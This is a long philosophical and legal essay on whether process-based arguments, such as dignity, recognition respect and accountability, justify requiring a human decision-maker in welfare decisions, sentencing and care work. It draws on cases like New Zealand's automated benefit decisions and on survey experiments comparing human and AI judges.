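# Why a Human Must Do It: What Gives Process-Based Arguments for Human-in-the-Loop Requirements Their Force, in Sentencing, Medicine and Teaching

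## What it means to say that a human must do the task

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a human must take part in making a decision or doing a task. Such rules appear in law, professional codes and the policies of public offices. Most people who defend them expect a human to catch mistakes or to use good sense where a program would not. Others make the stronger claim that a human must decide, judge, care or teach even where a machine would do it just as well. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the stronger claim is true. Those who accept it disagree about why, and usually appeal to dignity, accountability, respect or the duties that come with a relationship or a role.

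### A correct refusal

Welfare offices make many decisions under fairly mechanical rules, and some governments now want software to make them. New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act received assent on 4 June 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). It allows the Ministry of Social Development, which runs the country's benefits, to approve an automated system to "make any decision" under specified provisions. The official disclosure statement, the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), defines an automated decision as one without substantial human involvement. The Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026) reports that officials who defended the technology before a parliamentary committee as a "no-brainer" said it would involve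 no generative AI.

The ministry's announced uses include suspending a benefit when the recipient does not answer a review, but not refusing a new application. In April 2025 the ministry told the public broadcaster RNZ (2025) that it would not use automation to decline benefits. The new power still seems broad enough to cover a refusal, so the following hypothetical case is plausible.

A woman applies for a childcare subsidy. An automated system compares her income with the legal limit, finds it thirty dollars a week too high and refuses her within a minute. The notice gives the limit, her income and how to appeal. She checks her payslips and the figures are right. She accepts that any officer applying the same rule would have had to refuse her, but she still objects because no person made the decision.

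Real complaints about automated refusals usually involve more than the absence of a human decision-maker. In *Case 1*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and colleagues from other countries discuss a restaurant owner who believes she qualifies for a €5,000 pandemic bonus. An online platform refuses her the bonus without explanation. A court can demand the reasons, check the facts and correct the result without asking whether a human should have decided. In the Estonian analysis, her right to sue does not depend on whether an algorithm or a person refused her. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, warns that automated adjudication may erode the right to be heard, the right to adequate reasons and meaningful human oversight. The childcare applicant was given reasons, a correct result and a way to appeal. Her complaint is only that no person made the decision, so she has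 to show that this matters by itself.

### A gate or a switch

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify these arrangements by the human's causal role. A human is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that human's contribution. A human is *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the human can step in to prevent, change or override one. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

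An officer is a gate if a refusal takes effect only when she presses "approve", and a switch if it takes effect after two days unless she presses "stop". Her screen may look much the same either way, and a well-known scale of automation puts the two arrangements on adjacent levels. But if she falls ill, the refusals pile up unsent when she is a gate and all go out when she is a switch.

For the Scottish Child Payment, only refusals require a human. According to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, the computer makes the award if the applicant meets the criteria and otherwise passes the case to a case worker. Whether that counts as a human in the loop depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process, a difficulty that Baum and Laux acknowledge. A human is necessary if the process includes only refusals, but not if it includes all applications, since the computer can make awards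 alone.

A human on the loop can act at different times. Baum and Laux call the role synchronous if the human can intervene before a particular decision takes effect, asynchronous if she reviews decisions later and adjusts how the system will handle future ones, and anticipatory if she sets the system's limits beforehand and revises them with experience. An officer who reverses a refusal on appeal does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because she acts late but changes that same decision. The New Zealand government promises this kind of review by a person when a decision is challenged. The childcare applicant would get a human only afterwards, and only if she asked, whereas her objection seems to call for a gate before the decision takes effect.

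A person's causal position doesn't determine how much they think about the case. A nominal human, who formally approves a machine's output without considering the case, is still a gate. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared human on the loop may therefore give better protection than a perfunctory one in it. An independent check requires independent judgment as well as the right causal position. Baum and Laux ask whether the human forms a judgment independently, as a judge may do with a risk score on the desk, or through the machine's picture of the case, as a surgeon does when viewing tissue boundaries in an augmented-reality display.

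### Two kinds of argument for a human

An argument that a human should take part is outcome-based if the reason given is that the results will be better, and process-based if the reason is how the task is done, even if the results are the same.

It is easy to mistake an argument about outcomes for one about process. *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026), an attack on the new Act by the New Zealand charity CCS Disability Action, has a title that sounds purely process-based, but most of its reasons concern mistakes. The charity argues that disabilities fluctuate and do not fit a rulebook, and that people who lack support cannot easily challenge an error. It also cites Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automation to chase welfare debts that people did not owe. These reasons are serious, but they weaken as the machine improves, so they do not support the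 "never" in the title.

The equal-results test separates the two kinds of objection. An objection to the machine is process-based if it would remain even if the machine's results matched the human's. The childcare applicant's objection remains because her case leaves her nothing to object to except the process. That doesn't make it a good objection, and there is a serious argument that it isn't one.

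### The case for judging only the results

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, makes that case for the courtroom, where one might expect it to be weakest. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) starts from the principle "Consider the Output, Not the Method" and proposes a contest. A program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the work without knowing who or what produced it. The program is an adequate substitute if it does at least as well as the average performer. When the task is judging, the panel grades written opinions by how persuasive they are.

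Volokh then imagines two machine judges. Judge Hal's programmers have given it the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent, which is hardly following rules in any ordinary sense. If Robby's opinions persuade the panel more often, Volokh would appoint Robby. He reasons the same way about compassion. A defendant who wants a compassionate *judgment* may get one from a machine, even if perhaps no machine can be compassionate. Volokh values a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility, but as "means to an end", which is fair and sound results at a reasonable cost.

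Volokh expects machine judges to give written reasons, and more of them than human judges do. Volokh's view also doesn't require measuring results in money or happiness. The evaluators could be Kantians who pick whichever judge reaches the decisions they think morally right. Volokh knows that some people think human dignity requires a hearing by fellow humans, but treats this belief mainly as a matter of public acceptance and leaves open whether it is true. Public resistance may be reason enough to reject machine judges, but it may also fade as people get used to them. Volokh does allow that a few disputes over a society's most important values might stay with an all-human council, without quite explaining why.

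Researchers have begun to run contests of roughly this sort. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not. Sympathy had influenced the human judges to a limited extent. "The AI was a formalist," Eric Posner says in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Whether that makes the model the better judge depends on what one wants from a judge, so someone has to choose a standard before the contest can show which is better.

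Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, extends the thought to every profession. In *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’* (2018), he recalls telling two thousand neurosurgeons that patients want health, not neurosurgeons. Similarly, litigants want a fair and final end to their disputes, not courts in particular. If a cheap vaccine prevented all cancers, nobody would ration it to keep oncologists in work. Susskind argues that insisting clients will always need a trusted human adviser confuses means with ends, and puts the interests of doctors, lawyers and teachers before those of patients, clients and students.

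Susskind also calls one mistake in the opposing camp the "AI fallacy". *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2023) describes this as the assumption that machines can do human work only by copying the way humans do it. The criticism is fair against anyone who infers from a machine's strange inner workings that it cannot do the job, but it does not apply to the childcare applicant, who admits that the machine did the job. Susskind later distinguishes "process-thinkers" from "outcome-thinkers". Publishers Weekly's review of *How to Think About AI* describes process-thinkers as people more interested in how AI works than in what it can accomplish. This distinction needs similar care, because someone with no interest in how AI works can still hold that a person should decide.

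The charge of confusing means with ends does apply to her. Suppose that the office gives in and assigns an officer, who takes three weeks to send the same refusal for the same reason. If the applicant can't name anything she gained, the requirement has delayed her answer by three weeks, taken up an officer's time and made other applicants wait longer. Her best hope is to show that a decision by a person is part of what the office owes her, and so is one of the ends. Susskind allows for this when he concedes that some practices might be worth keeping for their own sake, though he struggles to find an example. The philosopher John Tasioulas offers answerability and reciprocity as process values that the outcome view neglects, but he doesn't conclude that machines may never replace judges.

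### What makes the "must" binding

An "ought" has normative force to the extent that it gives someone a real reason to comply. Many have little or none. The fork ought to go on the left according to the rules of etiquette, but a host who puts it on the right may have no reason to move it. Defenders of the outcome view think that "a person ought to have decided" similarly has little or no force once the results are equal.

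Even if they are wrong and there is some reason to have a person decide, that reason might be weak. A pro tanto reason counts for something, but other reasons can outweigh it. In New Zealand, it would have to be weighed against the net NZ$158 million that the Ministry of Social Development expects the wider automation package to save over five years. Showing that a process matters is therefore only part of showing that a human *must* do the task.

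It also matters who holds the claim to a human decision. A directed duty is one that someone owes to a particular person, and whoever breaks it wrongs that person. If the office owes the applicant a human decision, she can complain on her own behalf even though the refusal was correct. The office might instead owe it to the public, which has an interest in officials keeping their powers. In that case, she has no more standing to complain than any other citizen.

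Whether an applicant can waive the requirement for a human officer depends partly on whom the duty is owed to. Many applicants would happily give up the officer to get an answer in a minute. If the claim is theirs and they can waive it, a rule that forces an officer on them goes too far. Scotland's Best Start Grant is an example of a softer rule. Eligible parents may receive certain payments automatically, or they may opt out and apply manually, in which case a case worker handles the application. If the duty is owed to the public, an applicant's consent cannot cancel it.

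The source of an "ought" is the value or relation that explains why it binds. People often confuse it with the motive for obeying. An officer may read every file because she fears an audit, but her fear does not explain why she ought to read them. A profession may also defend human judgment to protect its fees and still be right. The distinction also applies to oaths. Volokh treats a judge's oath as a motive for impartiality, for which good programming can substitute. But a person who swears an oath also takes on an obligation, and it is not obvious that programming supplies one.

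Legal authority is also a separate matter. New Zealand's Parliament has given the ministry power to automate decisions. *No human required*, a criticism of a government plan by the campaign group epicenter.works, says Austrian courts have long held that an automated decision counts as an act of state only if an official keeps "decisive influence" over it. So the same refusal could be valid in New Zealand but void in Austria. If the applicant has a moral complaint, she has it in both countries, though the law may determine what she can do about it.

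Several sources might support her. Dignity would do so if a person's worth forbids an office to process her like an item of stock. So might what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, if only another person can give it. Accountability may require answerability, that is, someone whom she can ask to justify the decision and who must stand behind it. A relationship may carry duties that neither party can hand to a device, as people often think of the bond between doctor and patient. A role duty, which someone has because of a position such as judge, doctor or teacher, may be one that the holder has to perform in person. And there is the constitutive claim, that an activity done without a human is no longer that activity, so that a machine could issue a prison term and yet punish nobody. (Baum and Laux's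 "constitutive" has a thinner, causal meaning: without the human, no output.)

The equal-results test should come before any of these, because if an objection fails it, there is no need to look for a deeper source. Dignity and respect come next because they apply most widely. If they can justify requiring a human at all, they may do so for a childcare subsidy, a prison sentence and a mathematics lesson. Accountability applies most clearly where someone exercises power over someone else. Relationships, roles and practices are narrower still, and have to be judged separately in sentencing, medicine and teaching before we compare the three and weigh the claim that a human must do the task against better or cheaper results. What the human would have to do comes last, because it depends on which source holds up. For example, an officer who must answer for a refusal needs to understand it, while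 one who must show respect may need to meet the applicant.

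## Test whether the claim is about the process or about results

The childcare applicant passes the equal-results test because she admits that any officer would have refused her. Real objections to automated decisions are harder to classify because the people who make them seldom say whether they would still object if the machine did as well as a person. Many have never had to consider it. One has to ask them, and their answer depends on exactly what they suppose to be equal.

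### What has to be equal

An officer and a machine might each wrongly refuse two applicants in a hundred, but not the same two. Their results would be equal on average, but an applicant whom the machine wrongly refused could still complain that the officer would have paid her. Someone else would have had the same complaint about the officer, so a legislature may reasonably look only at the average. Both complaints are about results, however. To find out whether someone objects to the process, we have to ask whether they would still object if the officer and the machine made the same decision in their case, after the same delay.

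One also has to settle what counts as a result. A refusal can humiliate someone, and a system that people distrust may lose their cooperation. Those are effects, so they count as results even though they aren't part of the decision. Only the identity of the decision-maker and the way the decision came about do not count. (If "a person decided" were itself a result, no machine could ever match an officer and the test would be useless.)

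Judged as claims about process, most of the familiar objections to automated decisions weaken or disappear. One such objection is that machines make errors. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. The story is a good argument for employing such people, but the argument is about results, because Taylor would have had no reason to want a person if a second program had caught the mistake just as reliably.

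The objection from bias is also mostly about results. If the machine refuses no more members of any group than a fair officer would, there is no biased result to object to. Part of the objection may still be about process, because a machine could take an applicant's ethnicity into account and reach the right answer, and she might resent that. But she would resent it in an officer too, so she needs a decision-maker that ignores her ethnicity, whether or not it is human.

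People who complain that a system is opaque may fear that its mistakes go unnoticed, in which case results equal to a human's should reassure them. Or they may think that the institution owes them reasons. A machine that gave good reasons would answer that complaint, but equal results alone would not, and neither would an official who gave no reasons. Huq also doubts that machines are generally harder to understand than people.

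An officer who considers context may notice that an applicant earned too much this month only because she received back pay, and the rules may let the officer ignore the extra. A machine with the same information and discretion could ignore it too. People may still want a human to think about her circumstances, even if doing so changes nothing.

An objection that does not survive the test can still be decisive in practice. If a ministry's software makes more mistakes than its officers, the ministry has sufficient reason to keep the officers, without any theory of dignity. The objections about ethnicity and about reasons survive the test, but neither is a reason to want a human.

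### Four further questions

To find out what a surviving claim amounts to, one can ask whom the office wrongs by leaving the human out, whether that person can waive the claim, whether a human involved in name only would satisfy it, and whether some other agent would satisfy it.

The childcare applicant says that the office wronged her. One way to test this is to look at the people a machine approves. If deciding by machine treats people as less than persons, it should wrong them too, yet it is hard to imagine Scottish parents complaining that only a computer approved their child payment. Perhaps they are wronged and have no motive to mention it. The more natural explanation is that the office owes something specifically to people it turns down, such as a justification from someone who will take responsibility for it. That would suggest that the wrong comes from a lack of accountability rather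 than a violation of dignity, although one example can't settle the matter.

If the office owes her a human decision, she can presumably waive it, so she can claim the option of an officer but can't insist that every applicant have one. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", which Huq reads as roughly this kind of opt-out. The option is of little use to an applicant who needs the money now if a human decision takes three weeks, so a government that offers it has to keep human decisions reasonably fast.

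Now suppose the office gives her an officer who approves four hundred refusals a day without opening a file. If that satisfied her, all she wanted was a signature, and it is hard to see why a signature should matter. If it doesn't, she needs the officer to consider her case. But the officer has little to do beyond confirming that her income is thirty dollars over the limit and that the law allows no exception. She might reply that a thoughtful officer would have pointed her to another benefit, or told the ministry that the limit was too harsh, but those would be better results, which the test excludes. She could still want either attention for its own sake or an officer who understands the refusal and takes responsibility for it.

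Finally, a program might read her letter, respond to every point in it and explain why Parliament set the limit where it did. If that would satisfy her, she wanted an explanation and not a human. If it wouldn't, she still needs more than a human, because she would hardly be more satisfied if the office gave her file to a thoughtful member of the public. She wants an official who has the authority to refuse her and a duty to answer for it. Her claim therefore depends on whether only a human being can hold that position.

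The applicant's claim is now narrower than it was at first. She claims that anyone the office refuses may ask for an official who has understood their case and will take responsibility for the refusal, unless they chose the quicker route. The claim may still be false, but she can now say what she would have gained from the three-week delay.

### Nine jobs for a human

Governments seldom ask such questions before they put a human in the loop. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that regulators notice something machines do badly and insert a person without considering how the two will work together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They take no common position on whether humans ought to decide, partly because, they admit, they generally can't agree with each other. They advise saying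 what the human is there to do, and they list nine possible roles. They don't sort these into process and outcome, but most are fairly easy to sort with the equal-results test.

| Role | What the human does | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors, adapts decisions to unusual circumstances, counters bias | Outcome |
| Resilience | Takes over in an emergency or stops the system | Outcome |
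| Friction | Slows decisions down | Outcome |
| Interface | Links the system to its users | Outcome |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | Outcome, for workers |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons, to make the system more legitimate | Either |
| Accountability | Takes liability or censure | Either |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof of action, or represents other people and human values | Either |
| Dignitary | Protects the dignity of the person whom the decision affects | Process |

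Whether the roles in the middle concern process or results depends on why people want a human to fill them. A regulator may want a person to give reasons because the public will then accept the system, which is a result, or because the office owes reasons to the people it refuses. Accountability is ambiguous in the same way. People may want someone to be blamed because it may make the next person more careful, or because the injured are due it regardless of its effect.

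Crootof and colleagues use a 2017 collision to show how badly the accountability role can go. The US Navy destroyer *John McCain* hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards. Two helmsmen then failed to see which station was steering because the on-screen notice was so small. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. A nominal human can do the job if it only involves taking the blame, but the captain could not do it if it involved justifying what happened, because nobody had given him an adequate understanding of the system.

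Crootof and colleagues point out that one person often fills several roles at once. Over time, the reason for one role can stop applying while the reason for another still holds. An officer who reviews refusals may both catch mistakes and answer for the decision. Once the machine makes fewer mistakes than the officer, catching mistakes is no longer a reason to require the review. It may even become a reason against it, if the officer starts overruling correct decisions. The need for someone to answer for the decision then has to justify all the burdens of the requirement by itself.

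### The case against a general right

Huq looks for a justification for a legal right to a human decision and rejects every candidate. Some jurisdictions already have something like this right. Huq cites Article 22 of the GDPR and a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

Accuracy across the population is the most obvious justification for requiring a human, but it supports the requirement only in some areas, and perhaps only for a while, because machines often make fewer mistakes overall. Another possible justification is a person's interest in taking part in a decision about herself and hearing the reasons for it. But a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. Officials also make many important decisions without giving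 reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

A different worry is about the decision procedure itself. Perhaps the state ought to act on reasons and treat each person as an individual, whatever part she plays in the proceedings. Machine-learning systems seem to do neither, because they find patterns in data about past cases. But an officer who applies a fixed income limit doesn't treat anyone as much of an individual either. The remaining objection is that automated decisions may harm people other than their subjects. That objection is about results, so it no longer applies if human and machine decisions have equal results for those people too.

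Huq also argues that concern for dignity can favor machines over human officials. An official may rank people in a hurry, air their failings or simply dislike them, and that can be humiliating. A machine decision spares them this, so it may be "more conducive to human dignity". Huq concludes that where an algorithm is flawed, the state owes people a better algorithm, and that the right worth having is a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Cary Coglianese, another American law professor, endorses this conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He adds that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with a fully automated tool, and that customers who have needed it are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute.

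Much of this argument rests on the claim that human officials are no better. That is a good reply to someone who thinks machines are uniquely opaque or cold, but a weaker one to someone who thinks officials owe people a proper hearing, because a court that bewilders defendants may simply be failing to give them one. Huq could fairly answer that a legal right to a human decision-maker would get the applicant one of the officials who actually exist. Anyone who defends the right therefore has to say what the official must do, and show that an ordinary welfare office could do it.

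Even if no justification supports a *general* right, one may support a right in particular domains. Huq is concerned with decisions that a state makes in high volume and with plenty of past data. These include welfare, bail and the predictive part of sentencing, but exclude many of the matters that courts settle at trial. The private relation between a patient and a doctor, or a student and a teacher, is also largely outside the argument. Coglianese notes that Huq also accepts that machines may do worse than people at choosing between fundamental values. But defenders of a narrower right need to do more than appeal to dignity or participation. They need to identify something in their domain that a decision about childcare subsidies lacks. The childcare applicant has the weakest case for such a right, because Huq's argument is strongest for decisions like hers.

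### What people prefer when the results are equal

Few people have had to choose between a human and a machine that they knew to be equally good. Researchers have tried to put people in that position, including in some early experiments about judges. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave 1,710 Americans a story in which a man loses a case about a damaged camera, bail or a sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm decided the case, and the researchers described both as highly competent. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure about 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale. A second experiment, which gave 5,086 people only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points.

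But the participants don't seem to have believed that the results were equal. In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%, while the feeling that John had a chance to speak accounted for only 2%. These shares rest on a strong assumption about cause and effect that the researchers could not check. Participants also thought the machine was fairer when it offered a hearing and an understandable decision, and rated it about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. So a good part of the apparent objection to machine judges was an objection to flaws that a human judge could also have.

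Simon Friis and James Riley made the supposition much more explicit in "Performance or Principle" (2025), summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated ten occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then with a more capable, imagined AI. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), the imagined AI "can outperform humans in core tasks" at a much lower cost. The share of occupations that a majority would automate rose from 30% to 58%. About 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits however good the AI was.

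This is stricter than the equal-results test, since the machine does better and costs less, and most of the resistance that people gave up must have been about performance. The remaining 12% are harder to interpret. Friis and Riley identified them with a scale of moral repugnance. Among other things, it asked people whether they would feel betrayed to learn that a job involved AI. Someone can say yes to that and still be thinking of results, because a childcare worker's "core tasks" may not include everything a parent hopes the child will get from her. Whole occupations are also rather broad categories. When Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals about their own use of generative AI, people drew the line between tasks. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution".

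Another approach is to keep the machine's work the same and change only who people think did it. Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues did this with messages of emotional support in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated identical AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive if they thought a human had written them. Ratings fell if people so much as suspected that AI had helped. Some participants would rather wait days or weeks for a human reply than get a chatbot's immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

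The words were equal in this case, but the results were not, because comfort is a result too and the label changed how much of it people got. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports a separate experiment on medical questions, in which participants gave the highest empathy ratings to replies that a chatbot had written and the researchers had attributed to a physician. If felt empathy were all that mattered, hospitals should have chatbots write to patients and doctors sign the letters. Most people would object to that, though partly because it deceives patients.

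Choices are better evidence when people know what they are choosing. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked 152 people to imagine themselves in twenty painful situations, such as arriving to visit a father who has just died. For each situation, they picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were always accurate. They chose the human deck 57% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies almost 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. Three further studies, including one about events in participants' own lives, found the same pattern. By their own ratings, many people accepted a worse reply to get one from a human. The preference was mild, though, and a quarter of the first group chose the AI most of the time.

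Research on judging from 2026 suggests that people may settle for very little human involvement. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. Adding a human judge to review an algorithm's recommendation removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the human hardly looked at the case, although among Black liberals it removed only part of the gap. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones.

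There is also some evidence on whether the process needs a human. *Position* (2026), a paper about making AI reason more like people, reports a survey in which participants chose between equally accurate systems, one of which reasoned as a thoughtful person would and explained itself. A majority preferred that system in five of sixteen domains, including bail and the allocation of medical care, but few cared which system predicted the weather. The participants could not choose a human, so we don't know how many would still have wanted one. But they did care about process, and a machine might supply some of what they wanted.

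### Whether the preference counts

Chen and colleagues think the fairness gap could itself be one reason to keep human judges, if not a decisive one. They also suggest that people who regard a court as unfair may be less inclined to obey the law, which is a point about results. The first point is more interesting, because people's wishes about how an office treats them surely count for something. But a wish can't create a duty just by being common. Even if most applicants in a town preferred a welfare officer of their own ethnicity, the office would not owe them one. If a wish for a human officer deserves more weight, something besides its popularity must explain why.

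Acting on a preference can also make results worse. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the human decision-making that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

A harsher view is that the preference is a bias, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Huq suspects that the demand for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" and expects that what people find dehumanizing today will seem mundane to their children. The experiments on judges lend this some support. Participants rated the algorithm lower partly because they doubted its accuracy, even after reading that it was highly accurate. A cursory review by a human judge was usually enough to win them over, so their preference seems to be an attachment to a familiar form.

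This explains the findings about therapists and clergy less well. A general prejudice against machines should have shown up across all 940 occupations, but Friis and Riley's respondents dropped most of their objections once they imagined a better machine. The objections that remained were to a small group of jobs being automated, many of which involve care or spiritual leadership. The respondents may be responding to something real about those jobs or may just be sentimental about them, and a survey can't show which. Huq's prediction doesn't settle the question either. People get used to a good deal of bad treatment, so their children's indifference to automated refusals would not show that the refusals were acceptable.

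The preference is therefore at best evidence that a process matters. That evidence is fairly weak in the welfare case, because few people have any special attachment to the officer. Friis and Riley trace the remaining resistance to beliefs about dignity, care and meaning. Whether a human must do the task depends on whether those beliefs are true.

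## Dignity and respect as the source

The belief that a machine's decision can offend someone's dignity is hard to assess, partly because "dignity" has two meanings. It can mean the worth that all people have equally as persons. It can also mean social standing, which comes with rank or office and varies from person to person.

### Equal worth and social standing

The idea of equal worth may have grown out of the idea of rank. Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, describes human dignity as a high rank that now belongs to everyone, or "nobility for the common man". The psychologist Steven Pinker has raised the puzzle that people say slavery is wrong because it takes away a person's dignity, but also say that nothing can take dignity away. Waldron answers that a person can have a status that others fail to honor. A free man enslaved by mistake is still legally free, which is why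 he has a complaint. Similarly, a welfare office can't destroy the childcare applicant's equal worth by using a machine, but it may fail to honor it.

If people have equal worth, it would be wrong for an office to use a machine in a way that gives some of them less consideration than others. If applicants with lawyers got an officer and everyone else got the machine, those without lawyers could fairly complain that the office ranked them lower. It is less clear that a machine that handles everyone alike would be wrong for the same reason. According to Waldron, part of a person's high status is that the law treats them as capable of applying its rules to themselves. The applicant's notice treated her that way, because it let her see for herself that the rule excluded her. An unexplained refusal would have denied her this status even if an officer had written it.

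If dignity means social standing, protecting it would mean keeping machines from taking over the work for which people respect the holder of an office. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, argue that judges owe much of their standing to giving reasons, and will lose some of it if opaque software reduces their need to do so. But this gives judges, not defendants, a reason to complain. Tamez and Symons imagine a stranger who spits near an appellate judge on her way to lunch, without knowing who she is. He affronts her as a person but leaves her dignity as a judge intact. Conversely, a machine could lower the standing of judges without affronting any defendant.

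Tamez and Symons also claim that AI does not change people's equal worth, and they infer too quickly from this that worries about AI and dignity are mostly about standing. They accept that we arguably fail to honor old people's equal worth if we leave their care to robots, even if the robots make them more comfortable. The childcare applicant can likewise complain that the office acted as if she were worth less than before, even if she doesn't think she is.

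### Recognition and esteem

Honoring someone's equal worth means respecting them, but "respect" is ambiguous too. We say that everyone deserves equal respect, and also that some people deserve more respect than others. Stephen Darwall showed in 1977 that both can be true, because there are two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect, or esteem, is a good opinion of someone's character or achievements, so it varies with merit. Recognition respect, which everyone is owed regardless of merit, means giving proper weight in a decision to the fact that someone is a person. A judge owes it even to a fraudster whom nobody esteems. A judge could also admire a defendant's courage and still deny her recognition respect by refusing to listen to her.

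Recognition respect is a natural source for a process-based argument because it concerns how someone decides. Two officers might send the applicant the same refusal even though only one took her seriously. Whether a machine could take her seriously depends on what respect consists of. In *The Phenomenology of Kantian Respect for Persons*, Kriegel and Timmons distinguish the functional role of respect, meaning what it does in a person's thinking, from what it feels like, and observe that analytic philosophers have written almost entirely about the role. A program might fill some of that role by responding to everything in the applicant's letter and ignoring facts that ought not to count against her. Darwall's definition doesn't obviously exclude such a program, so an argument for requiring a human has to add something to that definition.

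### Susienka's argument

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) argues that a machine's decision can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it is right.

1. Whoever decides a matter that gravely affects a person's life owes that person recognition respect.
2. Giving recognition respect in such a decision requires a moral agent who bears its weight. The agent must endorse this judgment for this particular person, aware of what it will mean for their life.
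3. An AI system is not such an agent.
4. So if an AI system makes the decision, the person does not get the recognition respect they are due. This wrongs them even if the decision is correct.

Susienka has in mind decisions such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. A judge who merely reports a system's output does not bear the weight of the sentence. The complaint would remain even if everyone knew whom to blame for mistakes, since there may be no mistake. Susienka thinks it is most serious where someone such as a judge or doctor already has duties to the person, and concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases. (Susienka counts Huq among the advocates of such a right, though Huq argues against it.)

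Susienka leaves public deliberation to settle which cases the right covers, accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, and would let people who have suffered biased treatment in the courts have an AI judge if they want one. The reason for requiring a human is therefore pro tanto, and the person the decision affects can waive the claim, at least sometimes.

### Which decisions call for recognition

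The childcare applicant would probably have trouble using this argument, because losing a subsidy can be serious but is not as serious as a life sentence. People deserve recognition respect in small things too, but giving "proper weight" to a person presumably takes more when more is at stake. A parking ticket, for example, doesn't require a human to bear the moral weight of the decision. This restriction is sensible, because without it the argument would rule out many harmless machines.

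Favorable decisions are a harder problem, as they were with the Scottish child payment. Suppose a program correctly orders a prisoner's release after twenty years. The decision is as grave as a refusal would have been, and no moral agent has borne the weight of making it. If the argument is sound, using the program wrongs the prisoner who is released just as it wrongs one who is refused. If only the prisoner who is refused has a real grievance, the state owes him something more like a justification than recognition, because people deserve recognition whether a decision favors them or not.

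Susienka also says that people deserve to have someone judge them as individuals, whereas an AI system judges them by their zip code or their parents' actions. This objection applies to systems that predict, though not to the childcare system, and Susienka overstates it by saying that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". A patient who learns that nine in ten people with her condition recover has learned something about her own prospects, and her doctor may have no better way of knowing. Human judges also rely on what became of similar defendants, usually without counting them. A defendant can reasonably demand that the judge or program deciding his case consider evidence that he differs from the group. This demand does not require a human, because a program may consider such evidence and a judge may ignore it.

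### Whether someone has to bear the weight

Bearing the moral weight of a decision seems to involve both taking responsibility for it and feeling how serious it is. Susienka thinks that a life-changing decision about someone "ought not leave us cold". A judge who felt nothing when handing down life sentences would be worrying, but perhaps only because cold people are often careless. If a judge has felt nothing on the bench for years, yet still reads every page, listens to every defendant, changes her mind when she should and stands by her sentences, it is hard to say what she has failed to give the defendants. Taking responsibility therefore looks more important than feeling, which may matter mainly as a sign that someone has taken responsibility.

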